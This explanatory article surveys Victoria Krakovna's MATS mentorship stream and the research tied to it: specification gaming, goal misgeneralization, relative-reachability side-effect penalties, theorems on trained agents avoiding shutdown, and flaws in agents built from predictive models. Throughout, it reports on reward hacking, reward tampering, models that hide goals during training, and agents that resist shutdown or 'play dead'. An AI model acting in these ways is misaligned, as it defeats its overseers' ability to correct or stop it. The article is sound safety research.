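# Victoria Krakovna's MATS mentorship stream

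## The start of the stream in 2022 and the research behind it

Victoria Krakovna is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. She has a doctorate in statistics and machine learning from Harvard, according to a University of Maryland talk notice. She also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. In the winter of 2022–23 she began mentoring newcomers to the field through MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative helped start the program, which was called SERI MATS in its first years.

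A MATS cohort consists of several parallel streams. Each stream has a research theme and a group of participants, led by one mentor or by several jointly. MATS now calls its participants fellows, but it called them scholars in Krakovna's first cohorts.

### How MATS worked, and when Krakovna joined

Applicants applied to a mentor's stream, and their answers to the mentor's questions largely determined who was selected. In the autumn 2022 call for applications, *SERI MATS Program*, the organizers asked for written answers to questions that differed by stream and warned that some were "quite hard". People could apply to several streams, and the organizers judged each application separately. They advised that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones.

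Accepted applicants trained online for six weeks, 10 to 20 hours a week. Selected scholars then did eight weeks of full-time research in Berkeley in January and February 2023. With their mentor's approval, they could continue for about two more months, in Berkeley or possibly London. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered stipends of $6,000 for the training and $16,000 for the research phase. Mentors met their scholars for one to two hours a week. The mentor chose the research direction at first, and the organizers expected scholars to develop their own as the program went on.

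A mentor who gives one or two hours a week can choose the question for one of the stream's papers and correct its course, but the scholars must do most of the work. The balance varied between mentors. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, 2023), the program's review of its following cohort, reported that about a quarter of scholars had "total creative control" over their direction, another quarter chose from a list or received a project, and the rest fell in between. It also reported that the program accepted 69 of 461 applicants into training, or about 15%, but that individual mentors' rates ranged from zero, for one who found no application good enough, to 31%.

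MATS has kept the same outline but lengthened the phases. It now runs a main program of 10 to 12 weeks and a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and still tells participants to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor.

Krakovna's first cohort was Winter 2022–23, which had 58 scholars and 17 mentors, according to MATS. She was not among the six mentors named in the call for the preceding summer, but the autumn call included her. She returned for Summer 2023 and gave one of that summer's 23 guest seminars. That cohort had 15 mentors, ten of them returning, and 60 scholars in the research phase. She was not among the mentors announced for the next cohort, Winter 2023–24.

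It is harder to establish what her stream set out to study. The organizers published the stream descriptions on the program's website, separately from the call. utilistrutil and colleagues list a dozen research agendas for Summer 2023 without matching them to mentors. One of them, "Powerseeking in language models", is closest to Krakovna's work of that year. Longterm Wiki's *Victoria Krakovna* reproduces her publication list, which marks two papers as "MATS project", one of them about agents that do not seek power. The agenda was probably hers, but it could have been Dan Hendrycks's, since he was a mentor in both cohorts and had co-authored a benchmark that measures, among other things, power-seeking in language models.

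Krakovna's own research covers specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and side effects, none of which appears in the twelve agendas. She did most of this research at DeepMind before she had any scholars. Her biography on MATS's *Victoria Krakovna* page lists power-seeking incentives, specification gaming and side effects as past research, and she co-authored DeepMind's 2022 work on goal misgeneralization. A scholar who joined her in 2022 would have had to read about all four topics.

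### Rewards, policies and specification gaming

Most of this work uses a simple model of decision-making called the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of possible states of the world and a set of actions the agent can take. For each state and action, it specifies the probability of each possible next state and a number called the reward. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy by trial and error until it collects a lot of reward over time, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. Much of the trouble arises because the designer's wishes enter the model only through the reward.

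Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example, taken from earlier robotics research, in which a simulated arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. That face is high when the red block rests on the blue one, but also when the red block lies upside down on the table. The agent turned the block over, which was much easier than stacking it.

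A better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious once someone has seen the failure. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases and traced them to several causes.

One cause is reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for progress toward a goal. In the video game Coast Runners, designers rewarded a boat for hitting green blocks along a race course, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks. Designers can prevent this error by making the extra reward for each step equal to the change in some fixed score attached to each state. A loop that returns to its starting point then earns no extra reward, because the gains and losses cancel. Rewards of this kind, unlike the one for green blocks, are called potential-based, and they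 leave the best policy unchanged.

Other cases cannot be fixed so easily. An agent trained on human judgements of its grasping placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to hold the object. A simulated walker exploited a flaw in the physics simulation by hooking its legs together and sliding. An agent that acts in the real world could in principle alter the computer that stores its reward, or the preferences of the person it serves. The post calls this reward tampering.

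The post mainly argues that exact specification becomes more important as algorithms improve. A weak learner may never find the loophole in a slightly wrong reward, and so may end up closer to what the designer wanted than a strong learner does. But people also want these systems to be inventive. The post places the flipped block on the same spectrum as move 37, the surprising and admired move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and says there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

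By 2025 and 2026, the problem had moved from simulated robots to language models, which can learn to write code that merely passes faulty tests or to flatter users whose approval counts as reward. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues reduce such behaviour with a method they call recontextualization. They generate answers from prompts that discourage the misbehaviour, then train the model as though those answers had followed prompts that permit it. This reverses the priority of the 2020 post because it leaves the faulty reward unchanged and changes what the model learns from it. The paper came from MATS but probably not from Krakovna's stream, since she is not an author and the last author is Alexander Turner, who mentored alongside her in both of her early cohorts.

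### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which Krakovna co-authored, showed that a system can learn the wrong goal even when the designer gets the reward right. Training selects a model that scores well on the training data from a large family of possible models. Several of these may score equally well but act differently in situations that training never covered. The biases of the learning method and chance, such as the network's random starting values, determine which one the designer gets.

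Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained model stays competent in a new situation but uses that competence for the wrong purpose. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the model must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would be enough to make it perform the task. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. The definition doesn't require the network to contain an explicit representation of a goal, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

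Their running example came from an agent that other DeepMind researchers had trained for a different purpose. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It receives a positive reward for a correct visit and a negative reward for a wrong one, and it can observe the reward it has just received. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot too, even though it kept receiving negative rewards. The designers wanted it to notice the first penalty and start exploring.

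The word "goal" belongs in the name because the agent that kept its skills did far worse than one that failed to generalize in the ordinary way. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This ordinary failure was fairly harmless, since an agent that stands still or acts at random in this world usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1.

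A second experiment in the paper isolates the cause. In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but they destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always around in the first 25 steps, so "collect shields while there are monsters" and "always collect shields" work about equally well in training. Later in the long episodes, when the monsters were mostly gone, this agent kept collecting useless shields and missed apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen monster-free stretches, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. The researchers used the same reward throughout, so the improvement came from more varied experience.

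In specification gaming, unlike goal misgeneralization, the designer's reward is wrong. The arm that flips the block scores highly when it shouldn't, so a designer who watches the reward after deployment will miss the problem. The designer can catch goal misgeneralization this way, because the agent that follows the anti-expert correctly gets a low score. The remedy for the arm is a better reward, and the remedy for the agent is more varied training.

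The two categories can overlap, because in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had defined "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment. Under that definition, a designer who never shows the agent a misleading companion has also specified the task badly. The 2022 paper avoids the overlap by counting only the feedback as the specification. This convention is more useful because it separates errors in what the designer rewarded from errors in what the agent happened to encounter.

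*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind post on the same research, extends the argument to much more capable systems. It compares a model that does what its designers intend with one that has a different goal but knows that they would penalize it for showing this. Both behave well throughout training, so a correct reward cannot distinguish between them. This was hypothetical in 2022, and the post's real examples were the agent among the coloured spheres and a language model that asked needless questions before doing simple sums. Models that hide a different goal later became the subject of Krakovna's stream, under the name "deceptive alignment" on MATS's later *Victoria Krakovna* page.

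### Side effects and relative reachability

Rewards also go wrong when they leave something out. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room will reward the delivery and not think to mention the vase in the way. No one can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for an impact measure, which is a general penalty added to the objective for disruptions that the task does not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed one in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

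Their measure compares the state the agent has brought about with a baseline, a state that stands for how things would otherwise have been. It asks how many other states have become harder to get to. Write R(s; x) for the reachability of state x from state s. In a simple world without chance events, this is 1 if the agent is already at x, 0 if it can never get there, and γ multiplied by itself n times if the quickest route takes n steps, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With N states in all, the penalty for being in state s when the baseline is b is

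d(s; b) = (1/N) × the sum, over all states x, of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The agent then maximizes its ordinary reward minus β times d, where the designer chooses the weight β. Because of the "max", d counts only losses, so a state that has become easier to reach does not offset one that has become harder to reach.

An example world has two states, vase whole and vase broken, with the whole vase as the baseline and γ at 0.99. If the robot breaks the vase and no one can restore it, the reachability of "whole" drops from 1 to 0. "Broken" becomes easier to reach, so it adds nothing to the penalty, which is averaged over the two states and comes to 0.5. If the robot can restore the vase in ten steps, the reachability of "whole" is 0.99 to the tenth power, about 0.90, and the penalty falls to about 0.05. If the path through the vase earns 1 point, the path around it earns 0.8, and β is 1, the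 robot goes around a vase that can't be restored (0.8 against 0.5) and through one that can (0.95 against 0.8).

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues rejected it because it cannot distinguish degrees of harm. After one irreversible act, however trivial, the agent can no longer return to the baseline, so the penalty is at its maximum and further destruction does not increase it. A measure that takes every state into account continues to register new losses.

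The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula, and the obvious choices gave agents perverse incentives. The most natural baseline is the world's starting state, but the world also changes by itself and through other people's actions. If someone is about to eat a meal from a conveyor belt, the meal will soon be irreversibly gone, so an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to take the plate away.

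A second candidate is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. This baseline lets the diner eat, but it fails when the task is to prevent something. For example, the robot might be rewarded for lifting the vase off the belt before it falls. In the do-nothing world the vase breaks, so the baseline becomes "broken". That state has a reachability of 1 from itself but 0.99 from the state with the rescued vase, which is one step away. The resulting penalty is only 0.005 in the two-state example, but the robot incurs it at every step while the vase survives, and a large β magnifies it. The robot can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, which researchers call offsetting.

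The stepwise baseline in the paper's title avoids both problems. It compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step only. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so there is no penalty to escape. Turner and colleagues had already proposed this kind of baseline in their work on impact measures. On its own, it can miss delayed harm. When a robot sets a vase down on a moving belt, the vase is still whole at the end of that step, so the comparison detects no harm. The solution was to run both versions of events forward, with the agent idle in each, and compare the outcomes. In grid worlds built around these cases, the stepwise baseline combined with relative reachability avoided the bad incentives, while the simpler baselines and the simpler penalty did not.

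These were toy worlds, and summing over all states is infeasible in any realistic one. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a 2020 follow-up by Krakovna and colleagues, replaced the penalty with a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable, which gives a clearer reason for wanting the vase intact. The lasting lesson is that a penalty meant to make an agent cautious is itself an objective that agents can game.

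### Power-seeking

Relative reachability penalizes an agent for closing off options, but not for gaining them. Power-seeking, by contrast, means acting to keep or gain options and resources because they help with almost any goal the agent might have. The case that Krakovna and her scholars studied most is avoiding shutdown, since an agent that has been switched off has no options left. Earlier theory had found such incentives for most reward functions, and in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) studied the question for agents that learn their goals in training.

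## 2023 to 2024: whether trained agents resist shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar published their paper in April 2023, between her first two MATS cohorts. They wrote it at DeepMind without any MATS scholars, but her scholars built on it that summer.

The theory behind this work goes back to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and several colleagues. They proved that in many environments where someone can switch the agent off, the best policy for most reward functions keeps it running. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to agents that do not choose optimally.

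Both results come from counting over all possible reward functions. But designers do not pick rewards at random, and they use training to shape what an agent pursues. Krakovna and Kramar asked whether the incentive to avoid shutdown remains after that training.

### Goals that fit the training

They assume the agent learns a goal, which they model as a reward for each state of the world. This reward may differ from the one the designers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the trained agent's actions, in the states it visited during training, are the best available.

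Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both belong to the set. When other researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, a case of goal misgeneralization.

The set of compatible goals is usually very large, because the training data place no limit on the rewards of states the agent never visited. Swapping the rewards of two unvisited states in a compatible goal produces another compatible goal. This works only if the agent could not have reached those states during training. If it could have reached them but did not, a goal that gives them very high rewards does not fit its behaviour. The paper's proof requires this condition, although the paper does not list it.

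### Why most compatible goals favour staying on

Suppose the trained agent arrives in a new state where one action certainly shuts it down and the others lead elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar make these assumptions:

- The agent has learned a goal, and training picked it at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The agent values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones, so the discount factor γ is close to 1.
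- The agent cannot get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

Under these assumptions, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Here n is the number of states the agent can reach and keep returning to, provided that the visits add up to more than one after discounting.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose shutdown is the best choice for some goal. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but could collect the reward of some other state, X, repeatedly, so shutdown's reward must be higher than X's. If the two rewards are swapped, X has the higher one and the agent does better by staying on. The same swap works for each of the n states and produces a different goal each time, so every goal that favours shutdown comes with n others that oppose it.

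The formula n/(n+1) gives the minimum share of reward assignments in which the agent stays on, as a small example illustrates. An agent can shut down or enter one of three rooms, where it then stays forever. With γ at 0.9, a room's reward counts 10 times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), while the shutdown reward counts once. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 100, 3, 2 and 1 to the four states. In six of them, shutdown gets the 100 and the best room is worth only 30, so the agent shuts down. In the other 18, a room gets the 100 and is worth 1,000, so the agent stays on. The share is therefore three quarters, exactly n/(n+1) for n = 3. If the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, shutdown is worth at most 4 and the best room at least 30, so the agent stays on in all 24 assignments.

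The example also shows what the assumptions do. If every room had a reward of −1 and shutdown had 0, the agent would switch itself off to avoid endless losses. If γ were 0.5, a room next door would still count twice, but a room ten steps away would count about 0.004 times and no longer be included in n.

### What Turner and Thorstad objected to

Turner, who by then regretted the work on power-seeking theorems, doubted that real networks learn a goal from the set that fits their training, let alone a random one. His evidence was a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner. This training didn't constrain what the mouse would do in new mazes, so most goals that fit it would send the mouse to neither that corner nor the cheese. But the network tended to go to the corner and look for cheese there, as Turner had predicted from what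 training had reinforced.

Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong and that the set does not generally predict what a network will do in new situations. She made the narrower claim that one can predict power-seeking without knowing the agent's goal, and said that motivations of the kind Turner described would also lead to it. She also said she had not meant the result to cover language models. Turner still expected goal-directed systems to seek power, but thought the paper gave no valid argument for this.

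Turner has the stronger argument about the theorem. The figure n/(n+1) is a share of goals, and it is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each one. Without that assumption, Krakovna's prediction rests on the informal argument that staying on is useful for most goals. That argument may well be right, but it predates the theorems.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions how much such theorems show about existential risk. The usual argument for that risk requires agents that seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) points out that Krakovna and Kramar establish only shutdown avoidance, which is weaker because an agent can prefer to keep running without wanting control over anyone.

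*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) also disputes the counting, this time in Turner's original theorem. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the example above, let Dreamland have nine states alongside the three rooms, and let the agent stay in any of the nine. If the 12 rewards all differ, the highest is in Dreamland in nine cases out of 12, so three quarters of the goals now send the agent there. Designers would then have an easy fix for shutdown resistance, if the counting is sound. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is just another form of shutdown, the number of states does not predict its choice.

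Thorstad also objects to treating swapped goals as realistic possibilities. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had these values reversed, but that does not mean it could easily have happened. Krakovna and Kramar improve on the original theorem by letting training rule out some goals. However, they assume that training has ruled out none of the swaps in the new situation, so the objection still applies there.

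*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the idea that they will. It argues that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself, but without further information is just as likely to be attracted to it, so on balance it may still tend towards positions of power. This paper, too, does not conclude that advanced AI is a catastrophic threat, because the agents' values might make them avoid power or use it harmlessly.

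### Krakovna's threat model and the scholars' project

Krakovna shares some of these doubts. In 2023 she told AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, that she put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 15 years at around 10% (*Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*). Her central threat model was misaligned power-seeking, in which AI systems with goals that people did not intend seek power.

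Krakovna called the evidence for power-seeking quite uncertain, and thought AI systems at the time were not goal-directed enough to demonstrate it. She also considered the theoretical arguments that AI will become goal-directed inconclusive. She said her view of the risk rested about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on examples. One of her main uncertainties was therefore her theorem's first assumption, that the agent learns a goal.

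Krakovna supervised Evan Ryan Gunter and Yevgeny Liokumovich, scholars in the Summer 2023 cohort, who studied whether an agent that already accepts shutdown would still accept it after a small change in its surroundings. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves one theorem for agents that pursue a known goal almost perfectly and another that requires no goal.

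They focused on shutdown because if an agent accepted being turned off, people could stop it as soon as they noticed it doing harm. It would also have no reason to hide its intentions in order to stay on.

### A distance between worlds

To say that a small change is safe, one first has to measure changes. Gunter and colleagues describe each setting as an MDP and use an existing measure called the bisimulation metric. Two states are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar states afterwards. In one version of the formula, the distance between state s in one world and state s′ in another is

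d(s, s′) = the maximum, over all actions a, of (1 − γ) × |R(s, a) − R′(s′, a)| + γ × W(s, s′, a).

R and R′ are the rewards in the two worlds. W is the least effort needed to turn the probabilities of the next states in one world into those in the other, where moving probability between two states takes more effort the further apart they are. That distance is itself given by d, so the definition refers to itself, but the scholars prove that it has exactly one solution.

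The distance between two worlds is then the largest distance from any state in either world to the nearest state in the other. The worlds can have different numbers of states, so a test environment can still be close to a more detailed copy of itself.

To define safety, the researchers choose a set of "safe states" that the agent can never leave, such as being switched off. A world is safe with limits N and ε if every policy that scores within ε of the best one reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts. Gunter and colleagues prove that for any such world there is a distance δ within which other worlds are almost as safe. In those worlds, every policy that scores within ε/2 of the best one reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average, provided that no unsafe state lies within √δ of a safe one.

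### A robot with two off buttons

Suppose a robot has two off buttons. Pressing either one earns a point and switches the robot off permanently, while waiting earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the best policy presses a button immediately and scores 1. Any policy that scores within 0.05 of that takes at most about 1.5 steps on average to press one, so the world is safe with N = 2 and ε = 0.05.

Now suppose the buttons wear out and fail once in a hundred presses. The distance between the old and new worlds is about 0.0009. Pressing immediately is still best, and policies within 0.025 of the best score switch the robot off within about 1.3 steps on average, well below the theorem's limit of three.

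A different change of the same size makes the best policy unsafe. Button B now puts the robot to sleep instead of switching it off, and at each step the robot has a 0.001 chance of waking and being able to press again. Sleep is so similar to being off that the distance between the two worlds is again about 0.0009. But pressing B now scores 1.008, because the robot may wake and earn another point, while pressing A still scores 1. Under the best policy, the robot presses B, sleeps for 1,000 steps on average, wakes and presses B again, so it never switches off. Lowering the chance of waking can bring the two worlds arbitrarily close without changing the best policy.

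Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and compare it to digital organisms that behaved similarly in evolution experiments. Their own construction goes further than the two-button case, in which the robot has a working off button but does better by not using it. They redirect every route to the off state into the sleeping state, so no policy, not even the best one, can switch the agent off.

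The √δ condition excludes such cases. For δ = 0.001, it requires a gap of about 0.03 between safe and unsafe states. With the worn buttons, the nearest unsafe state is about 0.1 from "off", but the sleeping state is only 0.0009 away. To rely on the theorem, a developer would first have to show that the deployed agent has no near-copy of shutdown available, which may be as hard as the original problem.

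The theorem also does not give a usable value of δ, which may be tiny. The computation needed to find the distance grows in the worst case with roughly the fifth power of the number of states. The developer has to know which reward function the agent nearly maximizes, so the theorem does not cover an agent that has learned an unknown goal. The agent must also act nearly optimally, which is realistic in chess but hardly so in open-ended real-world tasks.

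### Fixed policies and language models

The other theorem does not use rewards and takes the agent's behaviour as given. Gunter and colleagues designed it with language models in mind. A state consists of the model's embedding of its input (the list of numbers representing the text at some layer of the network) and facts about the world that the model cannot observe. An action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the policy is the model itself. If a user rephrases a request slightly, the embedding and the probabilities of the model's replies both change a little.

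Safety here means the probability that the agent eventually reaches a safe state. This suits language models, which give almost any output some tiny probability, better than a demand for certainty. The size of a change is

½ × (number of states) × b × (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in transition probabilities),

where b limits how fast the model's output probabilities can change as its input moves. For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by less than B times this size, with

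B = 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states).

λ lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 when the agent can run for a long time before shutting down. By this measure, rewiring the off button is a large change, because the probability that button B leads to "off" drops from 1 to 0. Safety can only fall gradually, but it can rise suddenly after a tiny change, for instance when a state with no way out gains a small chance of shutdown at every step.

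The bound is weak in practice. With one safe state and λ at 0.9, B is 110, so a change of size 0.001 could lower the probability of shutdown by up to 0.11. With λ at 0.99, B is 10,100 and the same change allows a fall of about 10, which is no limit because a probability can't fall by more than 1. The size of the change can also be large. If there are 1,000 states, b is 1 and each embedding moves by only 0.001, the first term alone is 500, and a language model has far more than 1,000 possible inputs.

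### What a real application would need

A developer could estimate how often a model shuts down by running it many times in a sandbox, and Gunter and colleagues expect that b can be computed from the network. But the developer would also need λ, the shift in embeddings between testing and deployment, and proof that this shift is small enough for the bound to hold. The theorem guarantees that some threshold exists but does not give its value.

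More capable models make this harder. A model that is better at telling tests from real use will represent them differently, which moves the embeddings apart and weakens the guarantee. The scholars note that developers can at least measure this drift directly. They also suggest experiments to test whether models remain safe under changes larger than the proofs cover.

Their definition of safety would also need refining, because it counts an agent as safe even if it resists for a long time before shutting down. Developers could count only shutdowns within, say, five minutes. Gunter and colleagues also point to a stricter standard by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. It requires the agent to shut down whenever asked, ensure that people ask when continuing would do harm, and never cause harm by shutting down.

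The scholars do not seem to have written a forum post about the paper, and no later work seems to have extended its theorems. Research on agents that accept correction has since taken other approaches. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) shows how to alter a goal so that the agent obeys shutdown requests, but whether the agent meets Carey and Everitt's other two conditions still depends on the original goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across a class of environments with an off switch and a way to tamper with rewards. The scholars start from an agent that already accepts shutdown, and this result makes such an agent harder to obtain. Other researchers now test real models directly, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) provides a way to turn any record of an agent's actions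 into a shutdown test.

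## 2023 to 2024: why predictive models can make poor agents

A common way to build an agent is to train a model to predict what people or programs will do, then have it take the action it predicts a capable person would take. For example, a model that predicts a grandmaster's moves can play chess. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), Krakovna's other paper with scholars, describes two reasons why such an agent can act badly even when its predictions are as good as its data allow.

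Raymond Douglas, Jacek Karwowski, Chan Bae and Andis Draguns wrote the paper with Krakovna and presented it at a 2024 workshop on language model agents. Karwowski's CV lists the MATS project under 2023 and gives its subject as how power-seeking can arise in predictive models. The CV does not name the cohort, which could be winter or summer because both did research that year.

### Auto-suggestive delusion

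Auto-suggestive delusion arises when a model imitates someone who had information that is missing from the training data. Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed the problem in 2021. The scholars illustrate it with a stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always makes a profit. The model is trained on the trades and profits but not the trader's information. If rises and falls are equally common, it learns that half the trades are purchases and that every trade makes money.

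Both lessons are true of the trader. When the model trades for itself, it buys or sells at random and makes money only half the time, yet it still predicts a profit after every trade. In its data, a purchase is a sign that the price was about to rise. The model treats its own purchase as the same sign, although it had no information when it bought. Its predicted chance of profit after buying is

P(rise) × P(trader buys, given a rise) / P(trader buys) = 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1,

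while the true chance for its own purchase is just P(rise), or 0.5.

Language models can make the same mistake with text. Suppose a model lacks the information to identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, that name is part of its input. People who name an author usually know who it was, so the model treats its guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and bases later text on it.

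More records of the trader would not help, because they would repeat the same pattern. Training the model on records of its own trades would help. Half of those trades lose money, so the model would learn that the probability of a loss is 0.5. It would still lack the missing information and have to guess, but it would no longer be falsely confident and could learn to check or try again.

### Predictor-policy incoherence

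In auto-suggestive delusion, the model is wrong about something in the past. The scholars themselves identified a similar error, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, where the model is wrong about the agent's future moves.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left wins 60% of the time. Going right leads to a second choice, where one move always wins and the other always loses. The training data come from players who choose at random, so half of them go left, and half of those who go right then make the correct move. The developer conditions the model on winning, which means asking it which moves to expect in a game that ends in a win. By Bayes' rule,

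P(left, given a win) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 54.5%.

The model goes left more often because most winners in its data went left. But if it goes right, it always makes the correct second move, because no winning game contains the other one. Going right is therefore a certain win for this agent, yet it goes right only 45% of the time. It chooses its first move as though a random player will take over afterwards.

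The effect is stronger for longer plans. In the scholars' own example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and anything else loses. A model trained on random play opens with a heart two thirds of the time. In the left-or-right game, if the right-hand route needed five correct moves in a row, random players would complete it once in 32 attempts, and the model would go left 95% of the time. Such agents are too cautious because they avoid any strategy that depends on playing well for several moves.

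### Why retraining helps

The remedy is again to train the model on its own games. Douglas and colleagues prove this for a finite MDP in which the agent either wins or does not at the end. They define an operation G that turns a policy π into a new one:

G(π)(a | s) = the probability that π took action a in state s, given that it went on to win.

Applying G once to the random players gives the 54.5% above. To apply it again, the developer lets the resulting agent play, keeps the games it wins and trains on those. This agent never makes the wrong second move, so right now wins every time, and the share of left falls to

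(0.545 × 0.6) / (0.545 × 0.6 + 0.455 × 1) ≈ 41.9%.

Another round brings it to 30.2%. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of left against right by 0.6.

| Policy | Goes left | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 50% | 55% |
| Model conditioned on winning | 54.5% | 78.2% |
| Retrained once | 41.9% | 83.3% |
| Retrained twice | 30.2% | 87.9% |
| Retrained ten times | 0.7% | 99.7% |

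The general proof works backwards from the last move. At that move, each round of retraining multiplies every action's probability by its chance of winning, then rescales the results to add up to one, so the probabilities of all but the best actions shrink towards zero. Once the last move has settled, the chances of winning from the move before it are fixed, and the same argument applies. In the limit the policy is optimal, provided that the original players took every action at least occasionally. If nobody in the data ever went right, this retraining would never introduce that action.

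In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, a sequel begun partly in MATS, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) add that no round of retraining lowers the chance of winning. They also prove that, when the outcome of every move is certain, retraining has the same effect as asking more of the original model. In the example, retraining once is equivalent to asking for a sequence of moves that would win twice in a row. Left would win twice with probability 0.36. Right would win twice with probability 0.5, because a correct sequence wins every time. Left's share is therefore 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.5), which is 41.9% again.

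The sequel also corrects the definition of incoherence. The 2024 paper measures how much a policy changes when conditioned on winning, summed over all states. This measure combines failing to foresee one's own later moves with failing to always pick the best move. An agent could foresee that it will play correctly after going right, yet still choose each direction in proportion to its chance of winning, and so go left 37.5% of the time (0.6 / 1.6). This agent is not optimal, but it is coherent under the sequel's definition.

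### The experiments

The scholars tested both failures with small Decision Transformers, which receive the desired result at the start of a sequence and then predict the actions that lead to it.

To study auto-suggestive delusion, the scholars built a padlock game with 15 switches, in which the lock opens when all the switches match a secret code. A player flips one switch per turn. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five varied. The expert players in the training data knew the whole code, but the model could learn only the first ten digits. It also learned that the lock opens once an expert has set the last five switches, so it predicted success after its own guesses. The scholars then trained the model further on games it had played itself, labelling a game a failure if the lock stayed shut.

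They measured delusion as the gap between the predicted and true chances that the lock would open, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A forecaster who is certain of something that has a one-in-four chance of happening scores 1.39 on this measure. Retraining made the model's predictions much more realistic, lowering its score from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play opened 0.05%, so the expert games were still useful.

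To study predictor-policy incoherence, the scholars trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, conditioned it on winning and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They recorded 10,000 of its games, trained it on them and repeated the process. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score when going first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of retraining and 0.83 after two. Its score when going second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it had moved first in all the retraining games.

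The measure of incoherence did not fall steadily as the model's play improved. When the model went first, the measure fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. When the model went second, it fell from 6.06 to 5.20 and then rose to 5.68. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit. In the left-or-right game, too, the measure for the first move rises from 0.004 for the random players to 0.032 for the conditioned model before it starts to fall. But the results leave it unclear why the model improved, since training on games by a player who is trying to win could improve its moves whether or not incoherence had held it back.

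### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Developers of AI agents in 2025 and 2026 do much of what the paper recommends. They start with a model that predicts text, then use reinforcement learning to train it on its own attempts. If the theory applies to these agents, both failures should be less common on tasks that resemble this training than on other tasks.

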